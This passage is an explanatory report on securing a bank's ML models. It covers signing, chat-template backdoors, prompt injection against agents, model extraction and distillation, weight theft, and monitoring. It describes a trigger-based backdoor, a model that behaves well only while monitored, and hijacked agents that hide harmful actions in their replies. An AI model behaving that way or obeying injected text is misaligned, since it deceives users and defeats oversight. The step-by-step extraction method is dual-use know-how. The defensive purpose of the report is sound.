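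MOAT can't catch a model that detects the monitoring and behaves well until it ends, although the researchers knew of no real model that did this. It also doesn't check the model's answers, so it would miss a backdoored fraud-detection model that makes ordinary system calls while approving the fraudster's payments. MOAT would therefore suit the scan in step 4, after a quick check for known attacks, but the behaviour tests would still be needed afterwards.

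### Signing many files at once

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately would let somebody combine January's weights with March's settings, even though every signature was valid. CoSAI therefore recommends one signature over the whole manifest. For k files and a hash function H, the manifest and signature are

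M = {(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₖ, H(fileₖ))}, s = Sign(private key, M).

The serving program first checks the signature s against M with the public key. It then calculates the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the one in M. The model passes only if the signature and all the hashes match.

Hashing a 131-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes a little over two minutes, but a program can save time by hashing several files in parallel. CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. A check made only at download would miss later changes to the files on the server.

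The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common format for these signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format. Organisations can sign with their existing keys or use Sigstore, a service that verifies the training job's identity and issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that a log of every signature makes it harder for a rogue insider to release a model in the company's name. A bank that does not want its releases in a public log can run a private Sigstore service.

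The signing software reached version 1 in April 2025. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released on 10 October, was still labelled "alpha", meaning early-stage. In July 2026, Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that version 1.2 would follow soon.

Adoption has started with the sites that distribute models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, has tested signing models automatically during upload. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. Maruseac described automatic checks by PyTorch and other frameworks as a future possibility, so the bank should build verification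 into its own serving program.

### One changed settings file

Suppose the bank's signed model has four files, which hold the weights, the list of payment fields, the model's documentation and the settings. The settings make the serving program block any payment with a fraud score above 0.80. After release, somebody changes 0.80 to 0.98. The weights and the payments' scores stay the same, but the bank now lets through most of the payments it would have blocked.

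At the next start, the serving program finds that three hashes match the manifest but the hash of the settings file does not. It does not load the model, and it raises an alarm. It would do the same if an engineer had changed the number for a good reason, so even a legitimate change needs a new approval and signature.

An attacker could also put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match. The attacker could sign the new manifest with their own key, and the signature would be valid, but the bank would reject it because the signer is not on its list of accepted signers. The attack would succeed only if the attacker could use the bank's release key or change that list, so the bank has to protect both.

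*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack of this kind on language models. A chat template is a small program, supplied with a model, that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. The researchers changed only the template, making it add hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared. Across 18 models, the trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, while questions without the trigger showed no measurable change. Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the altered files.

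Users can detect such a change by comparing the template with the publisher's original. But many organisations adapt templates for good reasons, so Fogel and colleagues warn that this comparison would produce many false alarms. A bank that signs its own approved template can compare the running copy with that version instead.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows only that the files have not changed since an accepted signer signed them, so a model with a backdoor planted in training would still pass verification. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

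The bank can attach signed statements about those qualities, known as attestations. The hardware attestation used in confidential computing is one kind. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its properties, such as a test score. A signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true. If a supplier reports 95% accuracy on easy test data, the signature makes the supplier accountable for the figure, but the bank still has to run its own tests.

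The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option that makes verification ignore extra files in the model's folder. This is convenient for temporary files, but an extra file could alter the model's behaviour if the serving program reads it, so the bank should leave the option off in production.

### Changes made after testing

Engineers often compress a model after testing to make it faster and cheaper to run. Quantisation, a common method, stores each weight with fewer bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits give 256 possible values about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a weight by up to 0.004. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067. These shifts can add up, so a fraudulent payment that scored 0.81 before compression might score 0.79 afterwards and no longer be blocked. An attacker who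 knows the rounding rule could choose weights that make the model behave well before compression and badly after it.

The compressed model also has new hashes, so the old signature no longer matches. CoSAI requires a new signature after quantisation, fine-tuning or any other technique that alters a model. Signing the compressed model without retesting it would make an untested model look approved. The table shows which checks the bank should repeat.

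| Change after testing | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Copying the files to another server | Signature verification |
| Converting the format without changing the numbers | Scan; comparison of outputs on fixed inputs; approval and signing |
| Quantising or otherwise compressing the weights | Scan; all behaviour and privacy tests; approval and signing |
| Changing a threshold, template or other setting | Tests of the behaviour it affects; approval and signing |
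| Fine-tuning on new data | Every step, including provenance for the new data |
| Updating the serving software | Behaviour tests; the model's signature remains valid |

Converting a pickle file to safetensors requires loading the pickle file, which can run any code inside it, so the conversion should be done on an isolated machine. Compressing a model without reusing the private data preserves any differential-privacy guarantee, but the accuracy results still need to be replaced with measurements of the compressed model.

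The easiest way to avoid repeated work is to compress or convert the model before step 1 and test the version that production will run. This is harder with downloaded language models. Fogel and colleagues note that developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers make many of the compressed files that people use. The developer's signature and test results don't cover those files. OMS version 2 is due to let a publisher attest that one model is a quantised copy of another, but the copy would still need its own tests.

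### Keeping a version to return to

A usable fallback includes the previous model's files, its manifest and signature, and the serving software it ran with. An older model may not work with newer software, or may require a payment field that the bank no longer collects. The bank should practise switching to the fallback, and verify the old files when it loads them.

A model's signature stays valid after the bank withdraws the model. An attacker could exploit this by reinstalling a genuine older release with a known flaw. The serving program therefore needs a list of currently approved manifest hashes as well as a list of accepted signers. When the bank withdraws a release, it should remove that release's hash from the approved list.

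Rolling back can also undo a deletion. If the bank retrained its model to remove a customer's records, those records still influence the previous release. The bank should mark that release as unsuitable for rollback and keep a different one for that purpose.

The fallback may also share the new model's fault, for example if both were trained on the same poisoned batch. Maruseac told OpenSSF that GUAC, another of the group's projects, could use signed provenance to list every model trained on a given dataset, so the bank could check the fallback before switching to it. If all the bank's stored releases used the bad batch, it may have to rely on simple rules and human reviewers until it has trained a clean model.

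## Protecting a deployed model from theft and hostile inputs

A signed and approved model can still give wrong or revealing answers, because its users choose what to send it. Without breaking into a server, a fraudster can vary a payment until a bank's model lets it through, and a competitor can collect enough answers to build a copy.

The bank can start by controlling who may send requests. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends giving each application only the access it needs and its own API token, a secret string that identifies the program making a request. The bank can then limit or cut off one application without stopping the rest. But authentication cannot show whether an identified user is honest, and some users never need a token. Customers, for example, query the fraud model with every card payment and learn the result when the shop's terminal accepts or refuses the card.

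### Inputs altered to cause a mistake

Evasion often works because many small changes add up. Suppose the bank's fraud model is a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the features and β is a constant. If an attacker moves every feature by δ in whichever direction lowers the score, the sum inside the brackets falls by δ × Σ|wᵢ|. With 50 features and an average absolute weight of 0.5, a shift of 0.1 in each feature lowers the sum by 2.5. A payment that scored 0.90 would then score 0.42, below the 0.80 at which the bank blocks payments.

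Real fraudsters have less freedom because they can choose the amount, the shop and the time, but not the age of the account or the cardholder's past spending. If they control only five of the 50 features, the same shift lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.88. The bank can therefore make evasion harder by giving weight to features that fraudsters cannot change. It can also reject impossible inputs, such as a negative amount, but this will not catch a fraudulent payment that looks legitimate.

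Another defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that training on a fixed collection of altered inputs soon fails against new ones. Only programs that search for the most damaging alterations during training have given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of alteration they search for. Researchers have regularly broken published defences with variants of simple, known attacks, so the bank's testers should know how a defence works and try to get around it.

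### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to separate commands from material it should only read. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts it in an email, web page or file that the model later reads for someone else. If the bank's chatbot summarises incoming letters, anyone who can write to the bank can attempt an indirect injection.

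Developers have responded with warnings in the prompt, extra training and filters that look for hostile text. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

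The gap arose largely because developers had tested against fixed lists of known attacks. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains, the prompts on such a list don't change in response to the defence, while an attacker who reads each reply can learn where the defence fails. The attacker only needs to be able to send prompts and read the replies. Filters are still worth using because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks, but the bank should assume that a determined attacker will get past them.

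*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in late 2025 in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models working as agents. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

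These figures are compatible with the 90% that Nasr and colleagues found. The contest rates count every attempt, including failed first tries, while Nasr and colleagues mainly measured whether a sustained search would find an attack that worked. When results are counted by scenario, the contestants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. As contestants kept trying, their successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts.

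The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than practice would be, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The models tested are also no longer the newest. When the researchers reran a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, a model that resists 199 attempts in 200 offers limited protection to a bank that receives thousands of letters a day.

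Using a second model to check the first may not help much either. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so the same text could get past both the chatbot and its checker. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for building limits into the surrounding system, including restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text separate from decisions about which actions to take.

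At the bank, this mainly means giving the chatbot's tools narrow permissions. The tool that looks up accounts should accept requests only for the customer who has logged in, and ordinary software should enforce that rule, because an attacker may be able to get a language model to break it. The component that reads letters can run without any tools and return only a few fixed fields, such as a date and a reference number. A hostile letter could still make it return the wrong date, but the component would have no way to send money.

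For actions such as changing an address, the bank can ask the customer to confirm. The confirmation screen should show the action the software will take, not the chatbot's description of it, because the successful attacks in the contest usually left no trace in the agent's own description of its actions. Output checks can apply similar rules, such as removing links to sites the bank has not approved.

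### Copying a model by querying it

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives three reasons for model extraction. A customer may want to stop paying for each query, and an attacker may want to search the copy for traces of the training data or use it to practise evasion. For a fraud model, the main danger is that an attacker will practise evasion on the copy, whether it was extracted through queries or stolen from the development environment.

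A logistic regression is particularly easy to copy if it returns exact probabilities. Rearranging its formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The attacker knows x and p, so every answer supplies one linear equation. A model with 50 features has 51 unknowns, the 50 weights and β. Fifty-one queries therefore determine the whole model if none of the resulting equations can be derived from the others.

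The simplest choice is to set every feature to zero. If the model returns 0.0474, then β = ln(0.0474 / 0.9526) = −3. The attacker then sets the first feature to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. If the model returns 0.1192, the sum is −2, so the first weight is 1. Another 49 queries reveal the other weights. If the bank rejects such artificial inputs, 51 varied but realistic payments will normally work just as well.

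A limit of 1,000 queries a day does not protect this model, because the attack needs only about 50. Even a limit of ten a day would delay the attacker by less than a week, and it would make the service useless to most honest customers.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on logistic models trained on several public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same classifications as the original on all the inputs they tested. They also copied models that they had trained on Amazon's commercial service, where one attack took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. That attack needed extra queries because the researchers first had to work out how Amazon transformed the inputs before passing them to the model. The bank would gain similar protection if its systems calculated some features from records that outsiders cannot see.

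Those experiments are ten years old, but the mathematics behind them has not changed. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) still describes equation-solving as a powerful threat to simple, widely used models such as logistic regression.

### What coarser outputs and query limits achieve

If the bank returns only "accept" or "refuse", the attacker can no longer write down exact equations, because each answer shows only which side of the model's decision boundary a payment falls on. The attacker has to find pairs of similar payments that get different answers and narrow the gap between them. Tramèr and colleagues found that an accurate reconstruction took about 50 times as many queries as with exact probabilities. They also tested a less exact method, in which the attacker repeatedly retrained a copy and queried the inputs that the copy classified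 with the least confidence. This took 827 queries on average to match the original on over 99% of inputs.

The table scales those averages to a model with 50 features. Actual numbers would vary with the model.

| What the model returns | Result for the attacker | Queries | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | Every weight | 51 | Less than a day |
| Labels only | A copy that agrees on over 99% of inputs | About 1,030 | Just over a day |
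| Labels only | A close reconstruction of the decision boundary | About 2,550 | Nearly three days |

Returning only labels therefore delays the copying of a simple model but doesn't prevent it. It does hide how high each payment scores, because multiplying all the weights and the cut-off by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged. But the attacker can still learn which payments the bank would refuse, which is enough for evasion.

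Rounding the probabilities helps less than returning only labels. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attacks on models with several classes. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels. A rounded score of 0.81 could stand for anything from 0.805 to 0.815, so each equation the attacker solves has only a small error, and extra queries can average the errors out. The bank can avoid the problem by sending full scores to its own fraud analysts and only the decision to the shop.

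Explaining a model's decisions can undo the benefit of hiding its scores. For example, a bank might tell a customer which features counted most in a refusal. The survey *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) describes an attack that copied a logistic model for diagnosing breast cancer in 100 queries, using labels and explanations of this kind.

Query limits protect complex models better than simple ones. When the models returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 108,200 queries to copy small neural networks, and the copies matched the originals on about 99% of test inputs. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would take more than three months. But an attacker may have many accounts. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on raising the cost of extraction, also warns that a provider cannot reliably tell copying from heavy legitimate use.

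*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that an attacker can also train a copy of a model on stolen logs of its inputs and outputs. A thief with the bank's logs would already have thousands of answers without sending any queries, so no query limit would apply.

Differentially private training does not prevent model extraction, because it limits what a model reveals about individual training records, not about its own weights. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private, but anyone can recover the weights with a few queries.

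### Large-scale distillation

An attacker can't recover a large language model's weights by solving a few dozen equations, but a competitor may be satisfied with copying its abilities. One way to do this is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but the company objects to competitors distilling its models in breach of its terms.

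In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign, so a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account might not have slowed it.

In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, published on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, used proxies to get around regional bans, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

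The agencies recommend that American developers watch for unusual patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with cloud companies and resellers. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. But if a provider cannot reliably tell distillers from other heavy users, some honest, paying customers will get worse answers without knowing it.

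Accounts differ on how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, the agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more cautious about its value in April. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said that the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals but could sell at a lower price. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also doubted whether the copies' abilities would last.

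The evidence that large campaigns took place is stronger than the evidence that they were important. Counts of accounts and tokens show how much the companies collected, but not how much worse their models would have been without that data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role across China's AI sector. Some of the agencies' details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. The "critical core" claim is therefore plausible for some models but unproven in general.

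An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that Google described one attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries. The article also expresses doubt that the US government's plans will deter Chinese developers. Limits on each account can make such attacks harder, but they cannot stop an attacker who can keep opening accounts.

### Theft of the weight files

Someone who steals the weight files gets an exact copy of the model without having to query it. The serving program has to read the weights, so an intruder who takes over that program or its machine can usually read them too. As in training, disk encryption does not stop such an intruder, but confidential computing can help.

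The bank can limit the ways to reach the files. Only the serving program's workload identity should be able to read them, and staff should not need to log in to the serving machines for routine work. RAND recommends firewalls, separate network segments and automatic blocking of suspicious traffic in both directions. A serving machine should be able to send answers to the bank's payment system and records to the bank's log store, but it does not need to contact unknown internet addresses.

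The outbound speed limits suggested for the training zone also suit machines that serve large models, because answers are small and weights are not. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 10 megabits a second the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds,

or a little over nine days. The same connection could carry about 600 text answers a second if each were 2,000 characters long. A limit that honest users would hardly notice can therefore give security staff more than a week to discover a theft.

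A thief can shorten that time to about 2.3 days by quantising the weights from 16 bits to 4 before sending them, and the slightly less accurate copy may be good enough. If ten serving machines each have their own limit of 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls all of them can send a tenth of the full file from each and finish in about 22 hours, so the limit should apply to the whole group. It should also include traffic to approved destinations, since an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers.

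A limit on transfer speed cannot protect a small model, just as it cannot protect a small file of personal details. The 51 numbers in the bank's logistic regression take up only about 400 bytes.

### What one answer reveals about its input

The deployed model's answers can also reveal private information about the person who asked. If a health app recommends insulin to a user, someone who sees the recommendation and already knows the user's age, sex and height may be able to narrow down the user's weight. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inference interface, where inputs go in and answers come out, therefore needs its own privacy protection.

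Their guarantee borrows from research on altered inputs. If small changes to an input cannot change the answer, the answer cannot reveal which of those slightly different inputs the user sent. Let f be a model that returns only a label. An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α,

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ closer to x than the distance R.

Suppose an observer sees one answer and has to guess whether it came from x or from a particular neighbour x′. With probability at least 1 − α, both inputs give the same answer, and the observer can only toss a coin. Otherwise, at worst, the observer always guesses correctly. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

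(1 − α) × ½ + α = ½ + α/2.

Jin and colleagues set α at 0.01 in their first experiment, which limits the observer to 50.5%.

Randomised smoothing provides this stability. The system makes N copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. If a two-class model gives the winning label to at least 90% of all possible noisy copies, the protected distance R is about 1.28 × σ. More noise can protect a wider range of inputs, but it blurs differences the model needs for accuracy.

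The first experiment used 100,000 medical insurance records and a model that labelled people as high-risk or not. The attacker knew everything about a person except their age, saw a high-risk label and worked out which ages up to 60 were compatible with it. Without protection, the median range of possible ages was 23.5 years. The strongest noise setting widened it to 29.96 years but reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 84.21%. With less noise, the range was 27.73 years and the accuracy 92.86%. These are modest privacy gains for the accuracy lost, although they might have been larger if the search had included ages over 60.

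The second experiment tested model inversion, in which an attacker repeatedly adjusts an artificial input until it resembles the training data for one class, in this case one person's face. The attack succeeded for 73% of the people targeted when the model was unprotected. Smoothing with 100 noisy copies cut this to 21%, with accuracy at 98.4%. More noise cut the success rate to 8%, but accuracy fell to 81.6%. Jin and colleagues also report a 4% success rate, which required still more noise.

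The face experiment is evidence for smoothing but not for the formal guarantee, because the system returned a label for every query without checking whether the guarantee held for that input. The experiment also used an existing attack with its recommended settings. Other defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them, so an attacker who knew about the smoothing might do better, for example by making larger changes between queries.

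Private training does not provide the same protection, because it limits how much a training record can influence the model. A health-app user's live input may never have been in the training data, and the app has to use that input to give a useful answer. The model could therefore be differentially private with a very small ε and still reveal the user's approximate weight. Robust Privacy does not remove anything the model has memorised, so an organisation may need both. Jin and colleagues leave open how to combine the two guarantees.

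They also compared the two methods on the face-recognition model. Reducing the attack's success to 17% lowered accuracy to 61.7% with their version of private training, while smoothing kept accuracy at 95.0%. But they ran private training with ε between about 3 million and 115 million, and they acknowledge that its privacy guarantee means nothing at those values. The comparison therefore shows that smoothing worked better against this attack than small amounts of training noise, but not how well training with a meaningful privacy budget would have worked.

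Robust Privacy does not stop model extraction. When Jin and colleagues distilled a smoothed image classifier, the copy became less accurate largely because the original had become less accurate. Smoothing hides small differences around each input, but an attacker who sends many varied inputs can still learn the model's overall behaviour.

The method also multiplies the computing needed for each answer, by 100 in the face experiment and by up to 5,000 in the insurance one. A bank could afford that for a small fraud model, but it would be much harder to justify for a large language model. The guarantee also covers only single labels, while a large language model answers in free text.

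## Monitoring each phase and protecting the logs

Some attacks will get past the controls on training and on the deployed model, so the bank also has to detect them in time to limit the damage. Monitoring means recording what happens, comparing it with normal activity and alerting someone when the two differ. The resulting records, called logs, are a new collection of sensitive data.

In a draft outline of controls for predictive AI published in January, NIST (2026) calls for real-time monitoring of every interaction with the datasets and algorithms during training, and of all activity involving the model after release. NIST applies the draft's controls against overload and data theft only to deployment and later maintenance, because it assumes that data theft may do less harm during training. That assumption does not suit a bank whose training zone holds years of customers' payment records,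 so the bank should monitor outbound traffic in both phases.

NIST also suggests separate identities for training pipelines, serving programs and monitoring programs. The bank can then let the serving program add log entries but not change or delete them, so that an intruder who takes over the program cannot use its account to erase the evidence.

Neither NIST nor RAND gives detection rates for the monitoring it recommends, and NIST leaves alarm thresholds to each organisation. The baselines and responses in the next two tables are therefore based on judgement, and the bank should adjust them after a few weeks of normal operation.

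### Signals in training

| Signal | Normal baseline | Likely cause of an alarm | Who responds | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to data | Nightly deliveries from known sources; corrections with two approvals | Faulty export; planted or relabelled records | Data engineers, then security staff | The delivery, and any run due to use it |
| Job identities | Each job reads and writes the same stores every time | New code; stolen credentials | Security staff | The job's credentials |
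| Network traffic | Connections to a short list of internal services | Misconfigured library; theft of records or weights | Security staff | The connection, then the job |
| Loss curve | The range seen in earlier runs | Bad data; wrong setting; crude poisoning | Training engineers | The run |
| Differences between checkpoints | Matching hashes; changes that the logged training steps can explain | Storage fault; edited weights | Training engineers and security staff | Use of the checkpoint |

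RAND recommends watching the training loss for signs of poisoning, but a small amount of poison barely changes it. In the 250-document study, the poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Even if the loss on poisoned text were 10 higher than on ordinary text, the average would rise by only

0.0000016 × 10 = 0.000016.

In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, the random seed alone shifted the final loss by up to 0.007, more than 400 times as much. A loss alarm can therefore help detect faulty data and wrong settings, but it will probably miss a small backdoor.

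The bank can learn more by calculating the loss separately for each data source. If all 250 documents came from a supplier of 10,000 documents of similar length, they would make up 2.5% of that supplier's text and raise its average loss by 0.25. An attacker could avoid detection by spreading the poisoned documents across many suppliers or by making them as predictable as ordinary text.

For checkpoints, the training job can record a hash whenever it saves one and check the hash before resuming from it. This reveals changes to the stored file, but not changes that an intruder makes to the weights in memory. To look for those, the job can log how far each training step moves the weights. If step t makes the change sₜ, two checkpoints cannot be further apart than the total length of the steps between them:

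‖w_later − w_earlier‖ ≤ Σ ‖sₜ‖.

A run of 1,000 steps of length 0.002 can move the weights a distance of at most 2, so a distance of 3 means something other than the logged steps changed them. The check misses small edits because training steps partly cancel each other and usually leave the weights well within the limit. An intruder who controls the whole job could also falsify the logged step lengths.

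### Signals in production

| Signal | Normal baseline | Likely cause of an alarm | Who responds | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query patterns | Each account's usual volume, timing and variety | New customer software; model extraction or a search for evasive inputs | Service operators and security staff | The account or its API token |
| Shifts in inputs | The same weekday and season in earlier years | Holiday sales; broken payment terminal; new kind of fraud | Fraud analysts and data scientists | Automatic decisions on the affected payments |
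| Refused or unsafe outputs | The usual rate per 10,000 conversations | Faulty update; attempts to break safety rules | Chatbot team, with privacy staff if data leaked | The conversation or the feature |
| Tool use | The tools and permissions each task normally needs | New feature; prompt injection | Security staff | The tool's permissions |
| Changes to the running model | Approved manifest hash and settings | Unapproved repair; tampering | Release engineers and security staff | The serving program, until the fallback is running |

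In a large service, a statistical test can flag a change too small to matter. If 2% of a million daily payments normally exceed $1,000, chance alone gives that share a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000,000), or 0.014 percentage points. A rise to 2.1% is then about seven standard deviations above normal, although the cause may only be payday. The bank should set the threshold at a shift large enough to affect the model's accuracy. This signal can reveal a widespread change in fraud, but it will miss a single fraudster because ten fraudulent payments barely move the overall figures.

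Counting queries per account can miss a campaign spread over many accounts, like the distillation Anthropic reported, so operators also need to look for groups of accounts with similar prompts or timing.

Failed attacks are also worth recording, because even the response to a command that the system cannot run may help the attacker improve the next attempt, as NIST notes.

People outside the security team can notice problems that automatic monitors miss. RAND recommends giving users a clear way to report harmful outputs and paying researchers who report jailbreaks. For example, a customer will recognise a neighbour's address in the chatbot's answer as a leak, but an output filter may not distinguish it from any other address.

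### Why most alarms are false

Consider a service that receives 1 million queries a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its monitor detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest queries. On an average day, it raises

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

The share of alarms that are real is 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%. Honest queries outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this share. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of its original level.

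If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking a day's alarms takes about 84 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. When 99 of every 100 alarms are false, staff may also start closing alarms without reading them.

A second, slower check can reduce the number of alarms that people have to review. If it keeps 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms, about nine real alarms and ten false ones reach a person each day, but one more attack a day is missed. The calculation also assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, when both may well flag the same unusual but honest query.

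Combining alarms by account also helps when an attack takes many queries. An honest account that sends 1,000 queries a day should cause about one false alarm a day. If false alarms were independent, such an account would cause ten or more in a day about once in nine million days. They are not fully independent, because a customer with unusual habits can set off the same alarm repeatedly, but ten alarms from one account still deserve attention sooner than one.

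Because few alarms are real, the bank is also limited in what it can safely automate. If it blocked every flagged query, it would refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests a day. A milder response, such as asking the customer to confirm a payment, does less harm when the alarm is false. The bank can reserve automatic shutdown for signals that almost never have an innocent explanation, such as a running model whose hash is not on the approved list.

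The 0.1% false-alarm rate in this example may be too low. Pallakonda and colleagues measured a rate of 1.73% for their command monitor, which would produce 17,300 false alarms a day from a million legitimate commands.

Training involves far fewer events than production, so the same monitor is much easier to use there. With 1,000 changes to the training data a day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm a day. Even at 1%, staff could investigate all ten, so the bank can set more sensitive alarms in training than in production.

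### Logs as a store of sensitive data

An investigator judging an alarm usually needs to see what the user sent and how the model answered. The fraud model's logs mostly repeat payment details the bank holds elsewhere. The chatbot's logs may contain things customers have told nobody else at the bank, such as an illness or a planned divorce. Training logs can also hold personal details, for example when a program prints the record that caused an error.

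In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz examined DeepSeek's public systems. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with chats and API keys in plain text. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) covered the discovery at the end of the month.

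The database gave visitors full control, so an intruder could have altered or deleted the logs as well as read them. The keys might also have given access to other systems. Wiz's researchers only listed the contents, so they could tell what an intruder could have taken but not whether anyone had taken it.

One of the two addresses that led to the database began with "dev", which weakly suggests a development server. If it was one, real users' chats had reached a development system through the logs. A rule that only separated training data from live databases would not have prevented this.

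### What privacy measures cost an investigation

The bank can reduce the harm from a stolen log in several ways, each of which makes some investigations harder.

| Measure | Privacy gain | Cost to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | A thief or reviewer sees fewer personal details | May remove the words that would reveal the attack |
| Short retention | Fewer records exist at any time | No evidence of attacks discovered late |
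| Sampling | Most conversations are never stored | Rare events are usually missing |
| Separate keys | Stolen files are unreadable without the keys | Slower searches; a lost key destroys evidence |
| Logged reviewer access | Discourages and exposes snooping | Approvals cause delay |

**Redaction** does the least damage to a log's usefulness when it replaces details consistently. A program can use a secret key to turn each account number into a code that is always the same for that account, so an investigator can follow one customer through the logs without learning who it is. If the codes were made without a key, a thief could calculate the code for every possible account number and look for matches. The same program can replace passwords and API keys, and investigators will rarely need the originals. Free text is harder to redact because the program may remove a name or address that is part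 of a hostile instruction.

Keeping logs for a short time works well when the bank notices attacks quickly. If it logs a million queries a day, a thief could steal at most 30 million records with a 30-day limit, compared with 365 million with a one-year limit. But the attacks on Ray clusters may have run for 14 months before Oligo discovered them, and 30-day logs would have shown only the last month. Security staff could delete the full text after 30 days and keep brief entries for a year, with the time, account code, model version and alarm result.

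**Sampling** keeps a random fraction s of the conversations. If an attack involves k conversations, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

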